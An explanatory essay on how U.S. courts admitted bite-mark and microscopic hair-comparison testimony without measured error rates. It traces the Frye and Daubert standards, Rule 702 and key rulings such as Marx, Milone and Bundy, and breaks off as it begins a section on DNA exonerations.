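# Unvalidated forensic science in court and lay deference to experts

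## Why a court has to rely on experts it cannot check

Forensic science uses scientific and technical methods to investigate crimes and prove them in court. Many of its older methods depend on a trained examiner who compares a mark or trace from the crime with one from a suspect and judges whether they share a source. American juries heard such testimony for decades. In the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), a committee that Congress had asked for reported that few published studies showed that many of these methods work. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) went further in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), concluding that nobody had ever meaningfully evaluated the reliability of many methods that compare such marks. Judges and jurors, few of them scientists, still had to decide how much weight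 to give the testimony.

One example is the 1987 Dallas trial of Steven Mark Chaney for the murder of John Sweek. The prosecution said a mark on Sweek's left forearm was a bite. *Steven Mark Chaney*, a case history by the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, describes the dentists' testimony. Jim Hales, chief dental consultant to the county medical examiner, had examined the arm the day after the murder. He testified that Chaney's upper and lower teeth "matched" the mark and that only "one in a million" people could have made it. Homer Campbell, a private consultant, said he was sure "to a reasonable degree of dental certainty" that Chaney was the biter. John McDowell, a board-certified dentist for the defense, called his own comparisons inconclusive.

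According to an appeal court's account, reproduced in the blog post *but most of all we have bite mark* (2018), the prosecutor spent almost all of his second closing argument on the bite mark. He repeated the one-in-a-million figure, asked the jurors what more they needed, and told them that this evidence was "better than eyewitness testimony". The jury convicted Chaney, and he received a life sentence and a $5,000 fine (*Ex parte Chaney*, 2018). He spent more than 25 years in prison before the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals declared him innocent (Texas Tribune, *Texas court throws out 1987 murder conviction*, 2018).

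Two of the three dentists who testified were sure, but the jurors could not check for themselves how many other people's teeth would have fitted the same wound.

### What a comparison has to establish

A feature-comparison method is used to decide whether a trace from a crime and a sample from a suspect come from the same source, based on features they share. The trace may be DNA, a hair, a fingerprint, a bullet or a bite mark. In PCAST's description, the examiner identifies features in each sample, compares the two sets, and then applies a "matching rule" that sets how similar the features must be to declare a match.

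In bite-mark analysis, an examiner compares an injury thought to be a bite with a suspect's teeth. The examiner must first decide whether human teeth caused the injury at all, then makes photographs or impressions of the mark and of the suspect's teeth and compares them. The examiner can conclude that the suspect could have made the mark, that the suspect could not have, or that the comparison is inconclusive. PCAST classes this method as subjective because the examiner chooses which features matter and how much similarity is enough. In an objective method, written rules settle those choices in enough detail that a machine could carry them out.

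For a match to count as evidence, the examiner has to establish both that the marks are similar and how rare that similarity is among other people. Jurors can often see the similarity for themselves, as when a witness lays a tracing of teeth over a photograph of a wound, but they cannot see how rare it is. In *United States v. Yee*, a 1991 DNA case that PCAST quotes, Judge John Potter said that without a probability figure, a jury cannot tell whether a shared pattern is as common as a picture with two eyes or as unique as the Mona Lisa.

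Jurors can sometimes judge from ordinary experience how likely a match is to occur by chance. If police find half of a torn ransom note at the scene and the other half in the defendant's home, jurors know how unlikely it is that two unrelated scraps would fit. PCAST contrasts this with an expert who testifies that a stretch of the gene DYNC1H1 is exactly 174 nucleotides long in two DNA samples. More than 99.9 percent of people have a fragment of that length, so the match proves almost nothing, but it sounds impressive and a juror would have no way of knowing how common it is.

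Examiners also make mistakes, and a figure for rarity leaves these out. Two rates describe how a method performs in an examiner's hands:

- The false positive rate is the share of comparisons between different sources that examiners wrongly call a match. At a rate of 5 percent, examiners would declare a match in 5 of every 100 pairs that have nothing to do with each other.
- Sensitivity is the share of comparisons between samples from the same source that examiners correctly call a match. At a sensitivity of 90 percent, they would find 90 of every 100 true pairs and miss the other ten.

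A false positive can come from coincidence, when two people have similar features, or from human or technical failure. Hales's "one in a million" referred only to coincidence. Even if that figure had been correct, the chance of a wrong match would have been higher, because a dentist could also have misread the wound.

The two rates together determine how far a match should move a juror. Dividing the sensitivity by the false positive rate gives what statisticians call the Bayes factor (BF). With the figures above it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, meaning that a match is 18 times as likely when the samples share a source as when they do not. The probability that they do share a source depends also on the odds against it before anyone made the comparison, which PCAST writes as POR:

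probability of a common source, given a match = BF / (BF + POR)

If the other evidence makes a common source as likely as not, POR is 1 and the probability is 18/19, about 95 percent. If the suspect is one of 100 people equally likely to have left the trace, POR is 99, and the same match by the same examiner gives a probability of 18/117, about 15 percent. PCAST concedes that jurors may disagree widely about the prior odds and that many would not follow the formula. Some commentators would therefore give the jury only the measured rates. If two witnesses place the defendant 1,000 miles away, a juror can then reason that a test with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 has probably erred in this case.

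To obtain such rates for a subjective method, researchers have to measure how often examiners' answers are right, without analyzing how they reach them. In a black-box study, many examiners judge many samples whose true source the researchers know, and the researchers count the errors. If 100 examiners each judge ten pairs from different sources and together call 50 of those 1,000 pairs a match, the false positive rate is 5 percent. Years of casework cannot replace such a study, because examiners seldom learn the right answer in real cases.

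PCAST uses two further terms, foundational validity and validity as applied, for what a court needs to know. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that researchers have measured and that suit its use. For example, a method would have it if several independent studies found that examiners agree with one another and declare a false match only 1 time in 50, provided that rate was low enough for the purpose. Validity as applied requires that a capable examiner used the valid method reliably in the case at hand and reported the result honestly. An examiner who used the 1-in-50 method but told the jury that error is impossible would not meet this second requirement.

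### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert, and the jury decides how much weight the testimony deserves. The judge may exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Unlike other witnesses, experts may give opinions even about events they did not observe. The other side can cross-examine an expert and call its own, if it can find and pay for one. The National Research Council noted that prosecutors usually have the advantage in getting experts in criminal cases.

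The judge's role in this work has changed a good deal since the 1920s, and each change has altered what someone without scientific training must be able to assess.

The oldest test for admitting scientific evidence comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. James Alphonso Frye, on trial for murder, wanted the jury to hear about a deception test that tracked his systolic blood pressure during questioning. The psychologist William Moulton Marston had invented it, and *Frye's Backstory* (2014) recounts his part in the case. The theory was that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes a conscious effort, which raises blood pressure in a recognizable curve. The trial judge excluded the testimony and also refused counsel's offer to have the test run in front of the jury. The appeals court agreed. It held that a scientific principle must have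 "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that this one had not yet done so among physiologists and psychologists.

Under *Frye*, a judge has to find out what a community of experts thinks and defer to it, which a lawyer can do without understanding blood pressure. The hard part is choosing the community. In 1923 the court looked to physiologists and psychologists in general and, as PCAST points out, did not poll people who worked with lie detectors. If it had asked only people who made their living from the technique, it could hardly have expected a skeptical answer.

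Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, did not mention general acceptance, and lawyers argued for years over whether *Frye* had survived the new rule. In its original form, Rule 702 allowed a witness who was an expert by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education" to testify if specialized knowledge would help the jury understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact. The wording required a judge to decide whether the witness was qualified and whether the testimony would help, but not whether the method worked.

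The Supreme Court settled that argument for the federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The justices held that Rule 702 had replaced *Frye* and that trial judges, as gatekeepers, must determine whether the reasoning or method behind scientific testimony is valid. They suggested that judges consider five factors, of which general acceptance among the relevant scientists was only one. The others were whether the technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control its operation.

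A judge who asks for an error rate must be able to tell a sound study from a poor one, but the National Research Council observed that judges and lawyers generally lack the scientific expertise to evaluate forensic evidence in an informed way. Trial judges also sit alone and often have little time for research. They may appoint their own expert under Rule 706, but they must then decide how far to believe that expert. *Daubert* does not make any one factor compulsory. The inquiry is "a flexible one", and an appeals court will overturn the judge's decision only for abuse of discretion.

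*Daubert* left open how courts should treat experts who rely on skill or experience rather than science. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999). A tire on Patrick Carmichael's minivan had blown out, killing a passenger, and the family sued the tire's maker. Their expert, Dennis Carlson, had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked at the tire company Michelin for ten years. He looked for four physical signs of abuse, such as extra wear on the tire's shoulder. If he found fewer than two, and found no rarer cause, he concluded that a defect was to blame. The trial judge excluded his testimony. An appeals court reversed, holding that *Daubert* did not cover opinions drawn from experience.

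The justices sided with the trial judge. They held that judges must check the reliability of every kind of expert testimony, because no clear line divides scientific from technical knowledge. Even a perfume tester who can tell 140 odors apart at a sniff may have to show that others in the trade would accept the way he prepared. The justices added that general acceptance does not help when the discipline itself is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example. An expert in court must show "the same level of intellectual rigor" as in ordinary professional practice, and a judge need not admit an opinion that is connected to the data only by the expert's own word.

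A lawyer could see most of the flaws that undid Carlson's analysis. The tire showed some trace of every sign he looked for, and he dismissed each as insignificant. He claimed to read fine differences in tread wear, yet could not tell from the tread whether the tire had gone 10,000 miles or 50,000. He had formed his first opinion from photographs and inspected the tire only on the morning of his first deposition. Nobody produced articles validating his approach, or evidence that other tire experts used his two-sign test.

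A 2000 amendment added the reliability requirement to the text of Rule 702. The testimony must now come from "reliable principles and methods", and the expert must have applied them reliably to the facts. PCAST matched these two conditions to two scientific standards, foundational validity and validity as applied. By 2016 more than half of the states had rules that followed key parts of the federal rules. The rest kept *Frye* or some version of it.

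### The lay evaluator's problem

All these tests leave the decision with a lay evaluator, a juror, judge or other person who must decide whether to believe an expert without the expertise to check the reasoning. Frye's lawyers explained in their brief that courts admit experts because inexperienced people are unlikely to form a correct judgment on some questions. But people who cannot answer a question unaided usually cannot tell a good expert answer from a bad one by examining the reasons, because that takes the same knowledge. Judge Learned Hand recognized this difficulty in 1901 and, in a passage that the U.S. Supreme Court quotes, described the expert as drawing on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind" to the jury's own. When experts disagree, as the dentists did in Dallas, the jury has to choose between them without that experience, and it is likely to rely on indirect signs such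 as titles and confidence.

A juror can defer to an expert, accepting the conclusion because the expert states it, or learn enough to follow the expert's reasons and test them, at least roughly. Learning enough sometimes takes little teaching. A juror who hears that 99.9 percent of people share the DYNC1H1 fragment can dismiss the match without knowing any more genetics, and the judge in Carlson's case did not have to become a tire engineer. That judge's method can expose an incoherent account, but an examiner whose account is coherent can still be wrong a third of the time.

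It is reasonable to defer to an expert, as patients do to surgeons, when there are independent grounds for thinking the expert is usually right. A measured error rate is one such ground. Jurors who could never compare two sets of teeth can understand that examiners took a test with known answers and got 5 in 100 wrong. They still have to trust that the researchers ran the test properly, but statisticians with no stake in the method can check that.

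If nobody has tested how often a forensic method produces a wrong match, the expert does not know the error rate either. Cross-examination can reveal that the figure is missing, but jurors still have to defer to the expert because neither questions nor explanations can tell them how often such a match is wrong.

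## Court rulings: how bite-mark and hair evidence was admitted

If nobody has measured a method's error rate, a judge must have some other reason to admit it. Judges who admitted bite-mark and hair-comparison evidence often explained their reasons in published rulings.

Bite-mark evidence first reached an American appeals court in 1954, in the Texas case *Doyle v. State*. *Identification from Bitemarks* (2014), a chapter in a legal treatise on scientific evidence, recounts the case. A burglar had left behind a partly eaten piece of cheese, and after Doyle's arrest the sheriff asked him to bite another. A firearms examiner and a dentist each compared the two pieces and concluded that the same teeth had bitten both. Doyle's lawyers argued only that the second bite amounted to a confession, which the sheriff had obtained without the warnings that Texas law required. They did not challenge the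 comparison method, and the court upheld the testimony without considering whether the method worked. Twenty years later, when another Texas defendant argued that bite-mark tests were unproven, the judges cited *Doyle* in rejecting the argument.

### People v. Marx

The California Court of Appeal's decision in *People v. Marx* (1975) led courts across the country to admit bite-mark evidence. Walter Marx rented a weekend room from Lovey Benovsky, a woman of about 75, and in February 1974 someone strangled and stabbed her in her home. According to the opinion, the coroner noticed an elliptical wound on her nose at the autopsy and took it for a bite. Her body was then sent to Dallas for burial. Marx defied a court order to let a dentist take casts of his teeth, and spent more than a month in jail before he complied. Five days after a dentist made the casts, and seven weeks after Benovsky's death,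 investigators exhumed her body and took impressions of the nose.

Three dentists testified for the prosecution. Reidar Sognnaes was the founding dean of the dental school at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had worked on identifying Adolf Hitler from his teeth. Gerald Vale was chief of forensic dentistry at the Los Angeles coroner's office, and Gerald Felando was in private practice. They agreed on 17 matching characteristics, some of them unusual, and concluded that Marx's teeth had made the wound. Vale told the court that he had refused to give a definite opinion on any earlier bite mark, but that this was the clearest he had ever seen. A fourth dentist testified for Marx.

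There was no jury. The trial judge convicted Marx of voluntary manslaughter, and the main question on appeal was whether he should have heard the three dentists at all. The appeal judges said that the relevance of the testimony turned on two postulates:

- Experts can, as a general rule, identify a person from his teeth.
- In this case Marx's teeth and the wound matched well enough for experts to identify him and eliminate other suspects.

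Marx conceded the general rule, because dentists routinely identify the dead from dental records. He disputed that anyone could identify a person from a bite mark. The two postulates do not address this point. Even if a person's teeth are unique and a wound closely resembles them, the resemblance identifies him only if skin records enough detail to distinguish his teeth from other people's.

The judges acknowledged that "there is no established science of identifying persons from bite marks" and that the record contained no evidence of systematic experiments. The experiments in this case included Vale pressing casts of Marx's teeth into the arm and nose of a willing police officer. California followed *Frye*, which required a method to be generally accepted in its field, so the lack of an established science should have been a serious obstacle to admitting the evidence.

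The judges got past the requirement of general acceptance by looking to the purpose of the *Frye* test. In their view, it protects the trier of fact, meaning whoever decides the facts at trial, from having to take a scientific hypothesis on faith. A lie detector produces marks on a graph that only the operator can interpret. The dentists, however, had shown the trial judge models, photographs, X-rays and dozens of slides, so he could see for himself how closely the wound matched the irregularities in Marx's teeth. In the words of the opinion, the trial court did not have to "sacrifice its independence and common sense". The judges added that the dentists had merely applied established techniques (X-rays, models, microscopes and photography) to a new problem. Admissibility therefore did not depend on general acceptance, although a lack of it might reduce the testimony's weight.

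The argument depended on a layman's ability to look at the exhibits, but that layman was the trial judge, not a juror. He seems to have kept some independence from the experts. He said the bite mark alone might have left him with a reasonable doubt, and that he had used it in "a more gross manner" than the prosecution's experts would have liked. The appeal judges also listed other evidence against Marx. He had given a false reason for staying at a motel on the night of the killing, and he had told a psychiatrist that he was in the house after Benovsky died.

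Looking at the exhibits is a weak safeguard against deference, because they can show that a defendant's teeth resemble the wound but not how many other people's teeth do. Suppose that one adult in 50 has teeth that would have left a similar wound. A city with a million adults would have 20,000 such people, and a cast of any one's teeth would look as convincing as the defendant's. The defendant's cast would look the same if the true figure were one in ten million. The judge has to ask the dentist which figure is closer, and no dentist knew in 1975.

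The point about established techniques has the same gap. *Identification from Bitemarks* argues that it concerns the tools, not the meaning of what they record. A good photograph shows a wound accurately whether or not the wound can identify anyone. The appeal judges noticed that experts themselves take a good deal on faith, and in a footnote they doubted that the average criminologist could supply the data behind fingerprint evidence. They did not treat this as a reason to ask the dentists for the data behind their own evidence.

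The judges came closest to the question of rarity when Marx argued that the dentists had relied on improper probabilities. In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court had rejected a statistical identification because the prosecution's probabilities were speculative and nobody had shown that the features were independent, which is required to multiply their probabilities. Vale, one of the dentists, had discussed probabilities with a mathematician and came away convinced that the number of possibilities was "very large", but he had not calculated a figure. The judges found no error, since no witness had engaged in "trial by mathematics". That reasoning rules out a speculative number but allows a dentist's unstated impression of the same number. *Collins* had faulted the prosecution for having no data, but here having neither data nor a calculation helped save the testimony.

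### From an exceptional case to a general rule

*Marx* involved unusual teeth and an unusually deep wound. A year later, the Illinois Appellate Court extended the method to apparently more ordinary teeth. Richard Milone was accused of murdering 14-year-old Sally Kandel, who had a bite mark on her thigh. He too was tried without a jury. Three dentists identified him as the biter, and four dentists for the defense either ruled him out or said that nobody could make a positive identification. The defense also produced writings by forensic dentists who disagreed about whether a bite in flesh could identify one person.

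The appeal court held in *People v. Milone* (1976) that the field had generally accepted bite-mark identification. It said that disagreement among experts affected the weight of the testimony, not its admissibility. It called identifying a suspect from a bite "a logical extension of the accepted principle that each person's dentition is unique". It also repeated the reasoning of *Marx* that the comparison was visual and the judge could examine the evidence without relying on a machine.

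The accepted principle came from cases in which dentists identified the dead, and *Identification from Bitemarks* explains why it does not carry over to bite marks. After a disaster, a dentist has a limited list of missing people and often a full set of teeth to compare with full dental charts. In a murder case, a huge number of people might have bitten the victim, only some of the biter's teeth leave marks, and flesh takes a poor impression of those teeth. People with different teeth can therefore leave indistinguishable marks.

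Later events in Milone's own case suggested as much. Police found a second murder victim in the same area, and investigators linked a possible bite on her body to a man named Macek. At least one forensic dentist, who had testified for Milone, judged the marks in the two cases indistinguishable. Macek signed a confession to killing Kandel and then withdrew it. This does not prove that Milone was innocent, and the comparison was irregular because Macek had lost all his teeth and the dentist had to use old X-rays. Milone served nearly twenty years before his parole. In 1994 a federal appeals court expressed sympathy but found no constitutional ground for helping him. The *Prante Defendant Appellee Amicus Curiae Brief* (2023) still cites *Milone*, 47 years after the decision.

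Bite-mark evidence became widely known through the 1979 trial of Ted Bundy for murdering two women in a sorority house at Florida State University. It was one of the first criminal trials televised nationally in the United States, according to The New York Times' *Mississippi Death Row Case Faults Bite-Mark Forensics*. One dentist matched models of Bundy's teeth to life-size photographs of a bite on one victim, Lisa Levy. Another reached the same conclusion from computer-enhanced photographs. Both told the jurors that people's teeth vary so much that the technique could identify a biter with high reliability. The prosecution had other evidence, including a resident who had seen a man leaving the house with a club and who pointed to Bundy in court.

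In *Bundy v. State* (1984), the Florida Supreme Court upheld the convictions and applied the argument from *Marx* to juries. The judges wrote that blood tests, breath tests and radar involve total reliance on scientific interpretation, whereas with a bite mark "the jury is able to see the comparison for itself". The California trial judge in *Marx* had seen the exhibits and said openly how far he trusted the dentists. Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can check whether they judged the models as independently as he did or simply believed the witnesses.

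The Florida ruling was also narrower than its later use suggests. Bundy had not contested the claim that teeth are unique, and forensic dentists describe his teeth as unusual. The judges decided that the trial judge had not abused his discretion, a much weaker finding than that bite-mark comparison is accurate.

### Citing earlier cases in place of data

Later courts seldom kept these qualifications. In *People v. Slone*, only three years after the court in *Marx* had found no established science, the California Court of Appeal held that the testimony of three forensic dentists had established general acceptance. In Missouri, the defendant in *State v. Sager* (1980) argued that bite-mark identification was not yet scientifically reliable, but the court affirmed his conviction. In *Mitchell v. State*, a defense expert said that the mark had too few unique characteristics for him to identify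 anyone. The Florida Supreme Court replied that it had already approved bite-mark testimony in *Bundy* and that the trier of fact should weigh its value.

Once enough courts had admitted bite-mark identification, others treated its age as a reason to keep admitting it. *Identification from Bitemarks* gives several examples. In 1994 the Minnesota Supreme Court declined to examine the method because it was "not a novel or emerging type of scientific evidence". A Michigan court held in 2003 that only new techniques need a hearing, and relied on an earlier Michigan case for the finding that experts accepted this one. In 2002 the Indiana Supreme Court noted that it had seen no reason to reject bite-mark evidence in 1977, when it was relatively new, and said that nothing before it showed the method had "become less reliable". This reasoning puts the burden on the wrong side, because the party offering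 expert evidence has to show that it is reliable, and nobody had shown that in 1977.

Mississippi's highest court changed its position on bite-mark evidence without explaining why. When Eddie Lee Howard first appealed his death sentence, in 1997, the judges noted that many scholars had criticized bite-mark identification and that scientists had little consensus on how many points must match. They reversed his conviction, and a second jury convicted him. Meanwhile, in *Brooks v. State* (1999), the court declared bite-mark identification admissible, reasoning that the defense could cross-examine the expert and call its own. In 2003 it upheld Howard's second conviction and said the testimony was admissible, again without discussing any research.

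Fabricant and Carrington (2015), in *The Shifted Paradigm*, trace the support for these rulings. A concurring judge in *Brooks* relied on *State v. Stinson*, a 1986 Wisconsin decision in which one dentist had claimed "no margin for error". The Mississippi court then relied on both cases in rejecting Howard's appeals. DNA testing later exonerated Levon Brooks and Robert Lee Stinson, but their cases remained authority for admitting bite-mark evidence. Fabricant and Carrington, who both worked for innocence projects, counted at least fifteen death-penalty convictions in which bite marks played a key part and the courts had relied on one another's acceptance of the method.

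A court that cites an earlier bite-mark ruling adds no evidence about how often dentists are wrong. If twenty courts follow *Marx*, all twenty rulings still rest on the evidence in that case, which came from one wound, three dentists and a police officer's arm. Judges have good reasons to follow precedent on legal questions, because similar defendants are then treated alike and courts don't have to rehear the same argument every year, but how often dentists are wrong is a question of fact.

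The rulings also changed the profession that judges were supposed to consult. According to *Identification from Bitemarks*, many forensic dentists, perhaps most, once doubted that they could identify a biter except in rare cases. The number of doubters fell after courts began to welcome the testimony. Andre Moenssens and colleagues concluded in a 1995 textbook that this wholesale acceptance "has transformed the profession". Under *Frye*, judges were supposed to rely on experts' acceptance of a method. With bite marks, much of the influence ran from judges to dentists, so the acceptance a later judge found among dentists was partly a result of earlier rulings.

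### Microscopic hair comparison

Hair evidence is older than bite-mark evidence, and the first appeal court to consider it was more skeptical. In *Knoll v. State* (1882), an expert testified that hair from a suspect's wheelbarrow matched the victim's in "length, magnitude, color, and in every other respect". The court reversed the conviction and warned that such evidence was "of a most dangerous character", according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison*. Giannelli (2010), in *Microscopic Hair Comparisons*, found that courts had nevertheless admitted hair evidence in numerous trials for over a century, even though nobody had established an empirical basis for it.

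The Kentucky Supreme Court remarked that trial judges could take judicial notice that hair comparison was admissible, meaning they could accept the point as too well settled to need proof. They therefore did not have to hold a *Daubert* hearing, in which a judge examines a method before the jury hears about it. The Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy (2013), the state's public defender, points out that this remark was not necessary to the court's decision, and that several kinds of evidence the National Research Council had criticized remained admissible under Kentucky precedent.

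Judges also cited hair comparison to support admitting bite-mark evidence. The Illinois court in *Milone* likened bite-mark comparison to the comparison of footprints, fingerprints and hair. At Bundy's trial, an analyst testified that hairs from a knotted pair of pantyhose had the same characteristics as Bundy's and could have come from him. The Florida Supreme Court later defended the dental testimony by comparing it to hair comparison, which Florida courts already admitted even though it could not identify anyone with certainty. Neither court cited a measured error rate for hair comparison.

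The clearest objection came from a federal district court in Oklahoma in 1995. In *Williamson v. Reynolds*, the judge wrote that he could not find "any indication" that hair comparison met any of the *Daubert* requirements, as quoted in the National Academies' *Hair Evidence*. He accepted that the examiner might have followed the procedures of the community of hair experts, but still called the results "scientifically unreliable". This separates accepted practice from reliability, which *Frye* tends to merge, since a whole community can follow the same procedure and be wrong.

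The ruling survived for two years. Williamson was a state prisoner who had asked a federal court to review his conviction by habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment. In 1997 an appeals court held that the test in such a case is whether the trial violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and not whether the evidence satisfied *Daubert*. It reversed the judge on this issue because he had used the wrong legal standard, which left open whether he was right about the science. Other courts went on admitting hair comparison, and Giannelli quotes a later decision in which the court said that the "overwhelming majority" of courts had found it admissible.

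Practitioners defended hair comparison in *The science of forensic hair comparisons* (Watkins, Bisbing and colleagues, 2004). They argued that the method draws on biology and microscopy, that empirical testing shows it to be good evidence of association, and that it satisfies *Frye*, *Daubert* and the federal rules. The claim about testing is the one that matters, and studies of examiners can confirm or refute it. They also pointed to guidelines, textbooks, training schools and decades of acceptance in court, but a profession can have all of these without being accurate.

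### What Daubert changed

Under *Daubert*, federal judges were supposed to consider testing and error rates, and many states adopted the same test or a similar one. This should have exposed the lack of validation behind bite-mark and hair comparison. But *Identification from Bitemarks* found only two federal cases that came close to applying *Daubert* to bite marks, and several state courts adopted the new test without changing their practice.

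In the Wyoming case *Seivewright v. State* (2000), an orthodontist testified that the defendant's teeth had made the bite marks a burglar left in a block of cheese. The trial judge refused to hold a hearing on the method. The state's Supreme Court cited *Daubert* and *Kumho Tire*, but it relied on a list of other courts that had admitted such testimony instead of examining the method's reliability. It still reversed the conviction, because the prosecution had not given the defense the orthodontist's résumé and report.

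In Louisiana, an appeal court held in 2000 that *Daubert* did not readily apply to two experts who had identified a mark on a defendant's arm as a human bite, because they had relied on personal observation and experience rather than "complex testing". The U.S. Supreme Court had ruled the year before, in *Kumho Tire*, that experience does not exempt an expert from scrutiny. However, the two experts did not say who had made the bite, and they admitted that they could be mistaken.

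A court could reject a dentist's bite-mark testimony without questioning the method behind it. In *Ege v. Yukins* (2005), a federal court in Michigan reviewed a murder conviction in which a dentist, Allan Warnick, had testified that of the 3.5 million people in the Detroit area, only the defendant's teeth could match a mark on the victim's cheek. The court found the testimony so "unreliable and grossly misleading" that it had denied her due process. It objected that Warnick had worked from a photograph, that several of his other cases had collapsed, and that he had put a number on his opinion. But for thirty years courts had accepted an even stronger claim from dentists, that everyone's teeth are unique and that the defendant's match the mark. The court focused on Warnick and avoided the question of whether other dentists were more reliable.

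Oklahoma went furthest in excluding bite-mark evidence. Its Court of Criminal Appeals ruled in *Crider v. State*, an unpublished 2001 decision, that opinions about who had made a bite were inadmissible because they failed the state's version of the *Daubert* test for expert testimony. Three years later, in *Garrison v. State*, the same court allowed a dentist to testify that a wound was a "probable bite-mark", without explaining what evidence showed that dentists could recognize bite marks.

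Lawyers share responsibility for this record with judges, who mostly rule on the objections that lawyers raise. An Alabama defendant complained that the molds and photographs lacked proper markings. A Connecticut defendant won a ruling that overlays made with Adobe Photoshop were inadmissible, though the court called the error of admitting them harmless. In Howard's 2003 appeal, the defense made legal arguments and, according to *Identification from Bitemarks*, raised none of the empirical issues. *Daubert* gave defense lawyers a better question to ask, but they needed the knowledge to ask it and usually an expert to support them.

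### Rulings after the 2009 and 2016 reports

The National Research Council's 2009 report gave lawyers much of that knowledge, and PCAST added to it in 2016. Cooper (2016), in *Forensic Science Identification Evidence*, concluded that American courts largely rejected challenges to identification evidence despite the scientific criticism.

In 2013, Judge Maxwell Wiley held a hearing in *People v. Dean*, a New York murder case, that was the first on the validity of bite-mark evidence since the 2009 report. Open Casebook's *The Persistent Past* includes excerpts from Radley Balko's 2015 Washington Post series describing the hearing. Mary Bush, who had run experiments with dental molds and human cadavers, testified for the defense, as did the statistician Karen Kafadar. New York follows *Frye*, so much depended on whose acceptance of bite-mark analysis counted. The prosecutor, Melissa Mourges,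 urged the judge to consult only people with training in bite-mark analysis who "have actually done real world cases", and not statisticians or law professors.

Michael Saks, a scholar of scientific evidence who filed a brief for the defense, compared this to asking astrologers whether astrology is valid. He also said that judges had always admitted voiceprint identification when they consulted only voiceprint analysts, and had always rejected it when they defined the community more broadly. If Saks is right, the choice of community decided those cases. Wiley sided with the prosecution and never gave a written explanation.

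In 2016 the Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state body that had examined Steven Mark Chaney's case, recommended that courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until further research validated them. The commission's recommendations do not bind judges, but Texas courts have deferred to it, according to Morgan (2024) in *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again*.

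The Mississippi Supreme Court also eventually reversed course and vacated Howard's conviction, in an opinion that Open Casebook excerpts. It cited new DNA tests, the weakness of the other evidence and a shift in scientific opinion, which no longer held that a bite mark could reliably identify one person. For evidence of that shift, the court still relied on the profession itself, citing revised guidelines from the American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies forensic dentists. The new guidelines prohibited the kind of testimony that Howard's jury had heard.

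The same revision did not help a prisoner named Hill in the federal Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in 2023. An examiner at his trial had declared a match, but the board now lets its members say only that a person is excluded or not excluded, or that the comparison is inconclusive. The judges quoted the new guidelines at length but refused to overturn the conviction. If they ruled for Hill, they wrote, "most convictions involving forensic evidence would never be final". That concern is real, since courts cannot retry every case whenever a standard changes. It is a reason to leave old verdicts alone, but it is not evidence that the match was correct. The following year the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear an Alabama prisoner's bite-mark case.

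In 2001, Oklahoma's *Crider* decision excluded opinions about the biter's identity. Texas bars bite-mark evidence, according to a June 2024 article by Morgan in an American Bar Association magazine. Morgan's statement in the same article that no U.S. court had ruled bite marks inadmissible is therefore too strong. It is closer to the truth if it means that no court had published a decision excluding bite-mark comparison altogether.

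Some judges now have better guidance on hair evidence. According to a ruling quoted in Michigan Courts' *Hair Analysis*, part of a handbook for the state's judges, the FBI agreed in 2013 that examiners had regularly overstated their conclusions. An examiner may say that a person could or could not be the source of a hair, which is a much weaker claim than many juries heard.

Federal rule-makers meanwhile addressed courts' habit, visible since *Milone*, of leaving doubts about an expert to the jury as matters of weight. *On Amending Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence* proposed new wording and criticized lower courts for applying *Daubert* and the rule "inconstantly and inconsistently". Under an amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023, the party offering an expert must show the court that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets each requirement of Rule 702, and that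 the opinion reflects a reliable application of the method to the facts. The committee that drafted the amendment explained that many courts had wrongly left these questions to juries. It also advised forensic experts who use subjective methods not to claim absolute certainty, or even a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", a phrase close to the one a dentist used against Chaney.

A judge who applied the amended rule as written would find it hard to repeat the reasoning of *Milone*, or to admit a method because the defense is free to attack it. But the rule binds only federal courts, and states prosecute most murders and rapes under their own rules of evidence. It also lets judges decide what counts as showing reliability, so a judge can still accept a list of earlier cases as proof.

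### What published rulings leave out

Most decisions to admit or exclude an expert are never published. Trial judges often rule from the bench, as Wiley did in substance, and even the record in *Marx* is incomplete. The defense stated its objection in an untranscribed discussion, so the appeal judges had to guess its exact terms. Appeals also come mainly from convicted defendants. If a judge excluded a dentist's testimony and the jury then acquitted, the exclusion would probably not appear in any published opinion, so the published cases may make judges look more accepting than they were.

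The reasons judges give in an opinion may also differ from their actual reasons. Morgan suggests that the judges in Hill's case may have feared freeing a violent man, since the bite mark helped to show whether he had taken part in the torture and murder of a child, but the passages Morgan quotes do not confirm this. In *Marx*, *Milone* and *Bundy* the prosecution had substantial other evidence. Judges who already thought a defendant guilty may have found the dentists easier to believe, though we cannot tell from the opinions whether they did.

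## Case records: exonerations and the review of FBI hair testimony

Court rulings show which experts judges admitted, but seldom whether those experts were right. In some old cases, evidence unavailable at trial has since shown whether they were. Lawyers and officials have also reread trial transcripts to see whether experts claimed more than their methods could support.

### How DNA testing checks an old verdict

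Police and courts sometimes keep blood, semen, saliva or hair from a crime for decades, so a laboratory can test it for DNA after the trial. The result does not depend on the judgment of the examiner who testified. Scientists have measured how common DNA profiles are, which nobody has done for bite marks or for the appearance of hair under a microscope.

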